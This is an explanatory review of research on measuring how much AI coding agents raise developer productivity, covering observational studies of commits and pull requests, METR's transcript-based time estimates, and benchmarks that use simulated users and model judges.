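Code hosts store every commit (a saved change to the code) and pull request, issue trackers show when a team finishes a task, and agents keep transcripts of their sessions. With these records, researchers can study real work by far more people than they could afford to pay in a trial. But developers or their employers decide who uses AI and when, so a difference in output may have a cause other than AI.

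### Busy people try new tools

A developer about to start a big project is more likely to try a new tool, and would have written more code that month anyway. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) checked how much this matters. They matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with developers who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. They then ran the same analysis on two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages software so it runs on any machine.

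In the first week after adoption, commits rose by 137% for GitHub Pro and 413% for Docker. Most of the increase had disappeared about five weeks later. After 21 to 30 weeks, the estimated increase was 14% for GitHub Pro and 23% for Docker. Demirer and colleagues treat the GitHub Pro estimate as no effect, but Docker may really help developers.

Over the same period, people who adopted agents that work alongside the developer made 109% more commits, so busy periods are unlikely to explain most of that increase. But a bias of 14 or 23 points would account for a large part of the 36% increase estimated for autocomplete.

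### Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents

In early 2026, Microsoft gave its engineers access to two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied engineers who used either one between January 5 and 11.

They compared these adopters with engineers who never used either tool, split at random into ten groups. Using 461 days of earlier records, they fitted a statistical model relating the adopters' merged pull requests to those of the ten groups. They then used the model to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the agents over the next 115 days, a method called synthetic control. The adopters merged 24.0% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

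That interval is much narrower than the one from the randomised Copilot trial at Microsoft, which ran from 2% to 53%. However, the narrower interval doesn't account for possible differences in the work the adopters had to do. If many of them were finishing a product that spring, the extra pull requests would count as an effect of AI.

As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the tools had arrived on October 6, 2025, and found a change of −1.1% (−10.6% to +8.6%). This is good evidence that the two groups weren't already diverging, but the check can't detect a difference that began in January, such as a new project that prompted engineers to try an agent. The 24% estimate is for early adopters who already had Copilot in their editors, so it doesn't measure the effect of AI compared with no AI.

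Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared different weeks of the same engineer's work. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without one, and 50.1% more when they used it on five or more days. This comparison controls for lasting differences between engineers, but not for differences between one engineer's weeks. An engineer has more chances to use an agent in a week with five days of coding than in a week with three days of coding and two of meetings. At one merged pull request per coding day, the first week would produce 67% more pull requests than the second even if the agent had no effect. The researchers sensibly call their result an association.

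The same problem affects their comparison of the tools. Pull requests rose by 24.9% in weeks with Copilot CLI and by 11.4% in weeks with Claude Code. The intervals are about four points wide, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers suggest that engineers may have used the tools for different work, and that GitHub may have fitted Copilot CLI to the way Microsoft works. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced the study.

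Microsoft could have avoided much of this uncertainty by choosing at random which teams got the agents first, much as it did with Copilot in Cui and colleagues' field experiments. A random rollout costs little more than a normal one, but some teams have to wait and others may ignore the tool.

### More code, but less of an increase in software

Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that a merged pull request isn't the same as the value it delivers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed the work further, using data on about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams.

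The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton, like Hua, used difference-in-differences to compare adopting firms with firms that adopted later or not at all. They argue that security checks, legal approval and pilots delay some purchases for reasons unrelated to a firm's growth. That is plausible, but a firm expecting a busy year might also buy sooner.

After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. To measure finished software, Chen and Stratton used Jira, a task tracker, to count resolved issues and completed "epics" (whole projects or features). Both rose slightly, but the increases were not statistically significant, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12%. They also used machine learning to predict how long each issue should take and found no sign that issues had become larger.

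Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. With agents, reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Suppose a team writes 20 pull requests a week and has time to review 22. If agents raise the number written by 23%, to 24.6, the team can finish only 22, which is 10% more than before, and the review queue grows by 2.6 a week. The gain is smaller if agent-written code also takes longer to review.

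Agents may still have affected output. The study can't distinguish a 10% increase in finished features from no increase, and a firm would probably be happy with a gain of that size. Jira issues also miss some useful work, such as tidying up old code that nobody listed as a task.

Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern on GitHub, where the estimated effects were smaller for outcomes closer to finished software. The table shows their estimates for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption alongside those from the other two studies.

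| Study and tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton, assistants | +12% | +9% | +5% | No significant change in issues or epics |
| Chen and Stratton, agents | +30% | +20% | +23% | No significant change, and at most +12% |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues, command-line agents | Not reported | Not reported | +24% (merged) | Not measured |
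| Demirer and colleagues, autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% (releases) |
| Demirer and colleagues, agents working alongside the developer | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% (releases) |

Someone could use the last row to report truthfully that agents raised output by 741% or by 20%. The largest figures are also averages of each developer's percentage change, which gives a lot of weight to people who rarely code. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. In the GitHub data, agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

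Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effects with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If AI made the earlier output unlimited, the next stage's output would rise by at most this factor:

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here θ is the weight of the earlier output in production. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily that output can replace human effort. The formula applies when σ is below 1, and Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25. If θ is 0.5, the factor is 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, so unlimited free code would raise output at the next stage by only 26%.

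The estimate of σ comes from the same shrinking percentages it is meant to explain, so it doesn't confirm that human work causes them to shrink. Agents may also write wordier code, which would inflate the figures in the first column without affecting releases.

More releases don't guarantee more users either. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

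### Activity, output and value

Lines of code and commits measure activity, resolved issues and releases measure output, and merged pull requests are somewhere in between. None of the three studies directly measures value, which is how much the work is worth to the people it is for.

Changes in activity can differ from changes in value because of task substitution, in which people do more of the work that AI has made faster. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests, with each document or pull request taking an hour. If AI halves the time for a pull request and the engineer still splits the day equally, daily output goes from four documents and four pull requests to four documents and eight pull requests.

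There are several ways to measure this improvement. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. METR shows that the gain in value should normally lie between these two:

speed-up on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ speed-up on new tasks

METR assumes that value equals √(documents × pull requests), which makes both kinds of work necessary. The table also includes METR's more extreme example, in which a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

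| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Gain in value | +41% | +124% |
| Speed-up on new tasks | +50% | +200% |
| Number of pull requests | +100% | +400% |

Counting pull requests greatly overstates the gain in both cases, even though the engineer is behaving sensibly. The figures would change with a different definition of value, and a team that needed only pull requests might really gain 100%.

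METR's inequality assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work accordingly. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged how much AI helped them, so this assumption may well be wrong.

Random assignment alone doesn't solve the problem of substitution. Some developers in METR's second trial said they now attempted different tasks, ones that suited agents. METR notes that time differences in such a trial may not represent differences in value.

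### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Agent transcripts show what the user asked for and what the agent produced, so researchers can try to estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand. In February 2026, METR published a test of this method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had generated in January.

METR measured the time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted only once, even if the person was using several agents at the same time. To estimate the time without AI, METR used GPT-4o to summarise the agent's actions. GPT-5 then used the summary and the code changes to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful part of the work. METR instructed it to leave out failed tasks, abandoned work and time spent setting up the agents.

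METR then divided the estimated time without AI by the observed time with it. This ratio ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across staff members. The person with the highest ratio averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. In METR's first trial, developers did one task at a time, so the trial could have missed any benefit from running agents in parallel.

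The author calls these figures a "soft upper bound" on the real productivity gain, for several reasons. GPT-5 probably overestimates how long the tasks would take without AI. When METR compared its estimates with 34 human ones, they were usually within a factor of two or three, but mostly too high. GPT-5 also tended to count a task as successful if the user simply left without complaining. Staff are also usually faster at their own specialty than a typical experienced engineer. Averaging over thousands of transcripts doesn't remove errors that mostly go in one direction, so even the figure of 1.5 might mean little or no saving.

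The observed time may also be too short. If someone types a message, reads code for 45 minutes and then replies, METR's method counts 20 minutes of work.

Another reason is that people don't use Claude Code all day. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with it and four hours in meetings. If the coding goes four times as fast, it would have taken 16 hours by hand, and the meetings would still have taken four:

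(4 × 4 + 4 × 1) / 8 = 2.5

The researcher therefore does the day's work 2.5 times as fast, not four times.

Task substitution lowers the gain further. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. In a sample of eight pull requests from one staff member, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken without AI. If the same share of the 16 hours in the example had no value, about 8.5 useful hours would remain, and the overall gain would be (8.5 + 4) / 8, or about 1.6 times. Cadillac tasks presumably have some value, so the overall gain should be between 1.6 and 2.5 times if the other estimates are right.

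The bound is soft because a person could also save time on work that isn't in the transcripts. Someone who used a chatbot for two hours of writing, and got a larger speed-up there than on coding, could gain more overall than the coding figure suggests. METR thinks this is unlikely for its own staff.

Epoch AI adapted the method to 7,524 merged pull requests in the public repository of OpenAI's Codex agent. Three models estimated how long each pull request would have taken without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. By these estimates, core contributors produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. The three models' estimates ranked the pull requests by size in nearly the same order, but for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The trend is therefore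 more reliable than the number of hours, and Epoch AI treats its result as an upper bound on the time saved.

### Can other researchers repeat the analysis?

Anyone can rerun Epoch AI's analysis because the code and the prompt are public. The largest studies are harder to check. Chen and Stratton used Jellyfish's private data, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues used Microsoft's usage logs and staff records. Outsiders can read the methods, but they can't try different control groups or look for errors in the data.

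Findings can change between versions of a study. Jellyfish summarised an early version of Chen and Stratton's work, which covered 500 companies, and wrote that code quality "doesn't seem to be suffering". In the August 2026 version, which has more firms and data on agents, Chen and Stratton report that more changes need revision. The new data may fully explain the difference, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

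Companies design public records to run a product and can change them at any time. On October 7, 2025, GitHub removed commit summaries and counts from its public activity feed (GitHub, 2025). The details were still available through another interface, but Harness, which sells an engineering-analytics product, said its system relied on the feed to collect some commits efficiently. A researcher who kept counting commits from the feed could mistake the change for a drop in work. Demirer and colleagues had already found missing dates in a public archive of GitHub activity, so they downloaded each developer's history directly. Those downloads leave out anything people have since deleted, so a later download could give slightly different results.

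Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) encountered a similar change in *AgentLogs*, for which they collected and publicly released 635,886 sessions, including failed ones, of agents that run on GitHub's servers. The number of sessions jumped in late November 2025. Of the 54,299 sessions in about two weeks, 35,080 were requests for code review, which were rare at other times. The jump probably occurred because GitHub temporarily recorded these requests differently. The dataset also doesn't identify the model used in 25.3% of sessions, which makes it harder to compare models.

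Public datasets can grow, too. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from open-source developers who have installed a logging tool. Between April and September 2026, the share of agent-written code that ended up in commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Over the same period, the dataset grew from 205 to 707 repositories, and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%, so changes in the sample, rather than better agents, may explain the rise.

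Researchers who reanalyze the data therefore need to state which version they used. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) gives the exact identifier of its 5,851-session copy of SWE-chat. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines SWE-chat with another public source, for a total of 20,574 sessions, and gives the collection dates.

SWE-chat also has a selection effect, because the tool doesn't save a session if the user abandons all of the agent's work. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to rate the success of the saved sessions, which averaged 73.2 out of 100. They calculate that if 20% of all sessions were missing and would have scored zero, the average across all sessions would be 58.6. AgentLogs largely avoids this problem by including failures.

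Neither dataset includes comparable work done without AI, so the datasets can show how people use agents but not how much more work people get done with them. Part of Demirer and colleagues' study comes closer to an open comparison. They identified Claude Code users by a settings file in public projects and measured those users' commits and releases from public histories. Other researchers could rebuild that part without Microsoft's data and test whether the result depends on the choice of control group.

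## Can the human side be standardised or simulated?

Records of real sessions show how people use an assistant, but researchers can't rerun those sessions with a new model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, describe an "unfortunate dilemma" between human studies that are too expensive to scale and benchmarks that leave people out. Researchers have tried to get around this by giving people the same tasks, tools and grading as models, or by having a language model play the user.

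### The same tasks for people and models

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that both people and models can take. It has 45 task templates covering software development, machine learning and data science. An AI agent fills in details such as the company, the amount of data and the function names, so each template can produce many versions. Models attempt a fixed set of 450 versions, ten per template. People get newly generated versions and work in a browser-based code editor with GitHub Copilot. Hidden tests grade everyone's code.

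The 45 participants were students or recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each did two tasks with Copilot and two without AI, with an hour per task. Copilot ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which had the highest pass rate of the five models tested alone.

| Difficulty | Claude Sonnet 4 alone | People alone | People with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.3% | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Medium | 0.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
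| Hard | 0.0% | 6.7% | 23.3% |
| All tasks | 0.67% | 18.89% | 31.11% |

People passed 28 of 90 attempts with Copilot, compared with 17 without it (p = 0.007). This is decent evidence that Copilot helped these people with these tasks. The figures for each difficulty level are less certain because the counts are small. On hard tasks, passes rose from two to seven.

The 0.67% largely results from how Luo and colleagues chose the templates. They kept a template only if Claude Sonnet 4 solved at most one of 20 versions, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved at most one of ten. If a model can solve 60 of 100 templates and researchers keep only the other 40, the model will score about 0%, although it could solve most of the original set. The gap between 0.67% and 31.11% therefore doesn't show how much a person adds in ordinary programming.

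The researchers also made the tasks confusing on purpose. One is based on a puzzle game in which the player removes matching pairs from a grid. The description doesn't explain what happens when a column becomes empty, so the solver has to work it out from an old program whose method is far too slow to reuse. Claude Sonnet 4 copied the slow method and ran out of time. After a participant told it to use a simpler strategy, the model suggested a faster version and wrote about 200 lines of code that needed only small corrections. Real projects contain old code and vague requirements, and participants rated the tasks as realistic (4.07 out of 5), but the researchers decided how common these difficulties would be.

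The comparison between people with and without Copilot is more informative, because the researchers didn't select templates by how people performed. But adding tedious work and a time limit probably made Copilot look more useful, while excluding tasks it could do alone probably made it look less useful.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their results will become outdated. They tested the models available in Copilot in July 2025, which are now far behind the best. If a current agent could solve half the tasks alone, the 31.11% would apply to people working with an obsolete tool. Running a new agent on the 450 fixed tasks is easy, but measuring how well people work with it requires new participants.

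The study cost about $1,800 in pay and $480 for Copilot accounts, compared with an estimated $74,000 in wages for METR's first trial. Participants got about $40 each for up to four hours of work, which few experienced developers would accept. Even at that rate, comparing two similar assistants is expensive. Detecting an increase in the pass rate from 31% to 36% would take about 1,400 attempts per assistant if the attempts were independent. With four attempts per person, that is 700 participants across both assistants and $28,000 in pay.

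### A benchmark with a simulated user

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) replaced the person with a language model in *CodeAssistBench (CAB)*. They collected 3,286 questions that people had asked about 214 projects on GitHub, along with the conversations that resolved them. In one conversation, a user wanted to change an app's network ports so that they wouldn't clash with other apps.

For each question, a model reads the original conversation and lists the satisfaction conditions that an answer must meet to solve the user's problem. For the port question, the assistant had to explain how to change the app's main port, point out that the user didn't need to open a second port, and provide a configuration without conflicts. When necessary, the system also builds a working copy of the project where the assistant can run commands.

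A simulated user then asks the question and compares each reply with the conditions. If something is missing, it asks a follow-up question, guided by real users' replies to similar answers. The conversation ends when the simulated user is satisfied or after ten turns. Another model judges the assistant's help as correct, partially correct or incorrect. If the project needs a working environment, the solution must also run.

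The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on a sample of the questions. On projects created after November 2024, the models gave correct help on 7.22% (Claude Haiku 3.5) to 16.49% (GPT-4.1 mini) of questions. On a sample that included older projects, the range was 13.58% to 29.14%. Both ranges were far below the 70% to 83% that models scored on programming questions in the style of Stack Overflow. These results are weak evidence about current assistants.

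Kim and colleagues had two software engineers assess 310 replies. The engineers agreed with each other on 78.28% of judgements, while the automatic judge agreed with them on 65.92%. Contractors separately rated 86.3% of the satisfaction conditions as accurate but only 65.7% as complete, so a reply could meet every listed condition and still leave out something the user needed.

These checks didn't test whether real users would have replied as the simulated one did. The simulated user also has the criteria for a good answer, whereas a real user may accept a wrong answer and discover the problem later.

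Some newer benchmarks have the same weakness. In *SWE-Journey* (2026), the simulated user can run the hidden tests before deciding what to say. A user like this can keep correcting an agent until the code works, even when a real user wouldn't have noticed the bug.

### How closely do simulated users resemble real ones?

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users of a chatbot. Each simulator pursued the goals of users in 5,000 real conversations about coding. A language model described how each user behaved, including how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers then grouped similar descriptions and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group.

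They measured the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The best simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a divergence of 0.246, compared with 0.028 between two sets of real users. It often failed to reproduce short, blunt messages, and added greetings and thanks that real users rarely wrote. Randomly alternating between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence only to 0.226.

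A simulator can be reliable in one respect without being realistic. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), for example, over 99% of the simulated user's messages were faithful to the bug report. The simulator therefore rarely invented requirements, but a real user might have forgotten many of the details in the report.

Other researchers give the simulated user the goals of a particular developer from a recorded session. They can't just resend the developer's messages, because a complaint that the first agent saved its changes too early would not apply to an agent that waited. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore give the simulator the original requests and the conditions for raising each one. They could turn only 109 of 11,260 sessions into tasks, partly because many depended on private or outside systems.

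*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested how well four kinds of simulator predict developers' replies in 89 recorded sessions. Each simulator saw a session up to a certain point and wrote the developer's next message, which a language model rated from 0 to 100 for similarity to the real one. The paper's own simulator scored highest, at 53.2, and the one from *SWE-Together* scored 51.3. When the simulators had to write three replies in a row, these scores fell to 44.9 and 40.4.

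The simulators made different errors. The *SWE-Together* simulator merely accepted the agent's work or told it to carry on at least once in 96.1% of its replays. The new simulator did this in only 5.6%, but in 52.2% it asked for extra work that the developer had never requested, such as another review of the changes. Either error could change how good an agent looks.

*Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) gives a more favourable result. In 59.65% of comparisons, the simulated message contained all the requirements in the developer's real message, and in another 29.82% the two messages shared at least one requirement. But these figures cover only the 171 of 210 replays in which both the developer and the simulator wrote a substantive follow-up. If the other 39 counted as failures, the share of full matches would be 49%.

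### Do unrealistic users change the scores?

The best direct evidence comes from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators, all playing customers of the same AI agent in 165 airline and shopping tasks, such as booking a one-way flight. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%.

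Simulated customers were probably easier to serve because they gave more details at once and complained less when something went wrong. Only 1.0% of messages from the GPT-4o simulator were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. The 14-point gap is for the simulator most favourable to the agent, so the typical gap is smaller. Four simulators specially trained to imitate people gave success rates below 63.6%, which the researchers attribute to difficulty following the instructions.

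Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to coding. A coding agent can often find a detail the programmer left out by looking in the code, but a customer-service agent can't guess which flight someone wants. The coding studies above show that simulated users behave differently from real ones, but they don't measure how much this raises or lowers an agent's score.

Scores on coding tasks depend on which simulated users the researchers choose. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested 20 assistants with several simulated users. The average pass rate was 81.39% with a professional who wanted detailed, carefully structured code, and 89.53% with someone who wanted brief explanations and simple code. But the assistants scored higher for meeting the professional's needs, with 96.49 out of 100 compared with 92.24 for the other user. Choosing more users of one kind could therefore raise one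 score and lower the other.

The number of messages the simulated user sends also matters. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users who reported bugs in styles found in 20,859 real development sessions, such as describing the problem vaguely or guessing the wrong cause. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks after one message (31.9%), but GPT-6 Astra had solved the most by the eighth (81.9%). With 72 tasks, each figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the exact order of close competitors is uncertain. Still, a benchmark that allows only one message can't show which agents use feedback well.

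### Can a model judge code as developers do?

Simulated conversations often need a judge as well, because tests can't show whether an explanation was helpful. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model was given two pieces of code or two chat replies and predicted which one a real user had preferred. These preferences came from votes on sites and tools such as Copilot Arena.

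The best judges were right 68% of the time for code completions, 67% for chat and 56% for edits that a user had requested, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures exclude cases where the judge's choice changed when the two options swapped places. Including them lowers Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on completions from 68.1% to 55.6%, and the best chat judge's from 67.4% to 24.4%.

Some disagreement is unavoidable because developers have different tastes. When Mittal and colleagues had other people predict the user's choice, the majority was right 83.3% of the time for completions, 70.0% for chat and 66.7% for edits. These figures are very uncertain because there were only 30 examples of each kind. Copilot Arena's users also tended to pick the completion shown on top, so some of their votes may reflect its position, which a judge can't infer from the code.

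Some of the judges' mistakes were systematic. In chat, judges preferred longer explanations of code, while people preferred shorter ones. For completions, judges gave more weight to whether the code's logic was right and less to whether it was clear. Training a chat assistant to score well with these judges would probably make it wordier.

A score designed to predict a practical outcome may be more useful than a judge that predicts votes. *Beyond Pass@k* combines ratings of code's readability, fit with the developer's style and ease of review into one score. In a study, people took 28% less time to review code optimised for this score. The score had a correlation of 0.92 with the pass rate, but with only six models, the true correlation could be from about 0.4 to 0.99.

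A judge's errors can distort a low pass rate badly. Let t be the true share of correct answers, s the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The reported pass rate is:

r = s·t + f·(1 − t)

If 10% of answers are correct and the judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, it reports a pass rate of 17%. More than half of the answers it accepts are wrong. Researchers can recover the true rate with t = (r − f)/(s − f), where r is the reported pass rate and s and f are the shares of correct and wrong answers the judge accepts, but they need people to check a sample of answers to estimate s and f. The result is sensitive to these estimates. If researchers estimated f at 5% instead of 10%, they would calculate a true rate of 16% instead of 10%.

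### Calibrating a simulation with a small human study

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, covering each type of work and both easy and hard cases. Researchers can then check whether the agents' ranking stays the same. If they choose the smaller set at random, they can also use it to correct the simulated score:

corrected score = simulated score on all tasks + average of (human result − simulated result) on the shared tasks

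Suppose an agent succeeds on 78% of 500 tasks with a simulated user. On 50 of these tasks, it succeeds 76% of the time with the simulator and 64% with people. The correction is −12 points, so the estimated success rate with people on all 500 tasks is 66%.

This saves less human work than it seems. With only the 50 human results, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 points either way. If the human and simulated results differ on 8 of the 50 tasks, the corrected score has a margin of about 11 points. If they differ on 16, the margin is about 15 points, which is worse than ignoring the simulation. Researchers can avoid this by giving the simulation less weight, but then it contributes little. Even a perfect simulator would disagree with people on some tasks, because two people using the same agent can also get different results.

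Comparing two agents may be easier, since an error that favours both equally doesn't change their ranking. But a simulator that reveals every detail at the start probably helps an agent that never asks questions more than one that asks good ones, so the ranking needs to be checked with people who use both agents.

Fifty human tasks would cost about $15,000 per agent at $300 a task, as in METR's first trial, or about $500 at CentaurEval's rate of about $10. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 220 tasks even in the more favourable case, which would cost $2,200 to $66,000 at the same rates. The cheaper option works only if students are an acceptable substitute for the people who will use the agent.

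Researchers need to repeat the human study when they change the simulator or the judge, or when new agents behave differently from those used for calibration. A simulator may also not work as well for another kind of task. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate people, almost tied for first among the coding-chat simulators that Mehri and colleagues tested. But in the customer-service study, it scored 46.9 out of 100 for overall resemblance to people, compared with 76.0 for the best simulator.

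Adjusting the simulator to match people can also fail. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect their findings, some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They recommend improving a simulator with one group of people and testing it with another, because a simulator adjusted to match one group may look accurate only for that group.

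Even a well-calibrated success rate doesn't measure how much time an assistant saves. Kim, Wu and Kim try to account for the user's effort by lowering an agent's score when it needs more messages than the original session. But a message that takes ten seconds to write counts the same as one that follows 20 minutes of reading code. A language model could estimate this time, but in METR's transcript study such estimates of working time were mostly too high. Calibrating them would require timing people as they work with and without the assistant.
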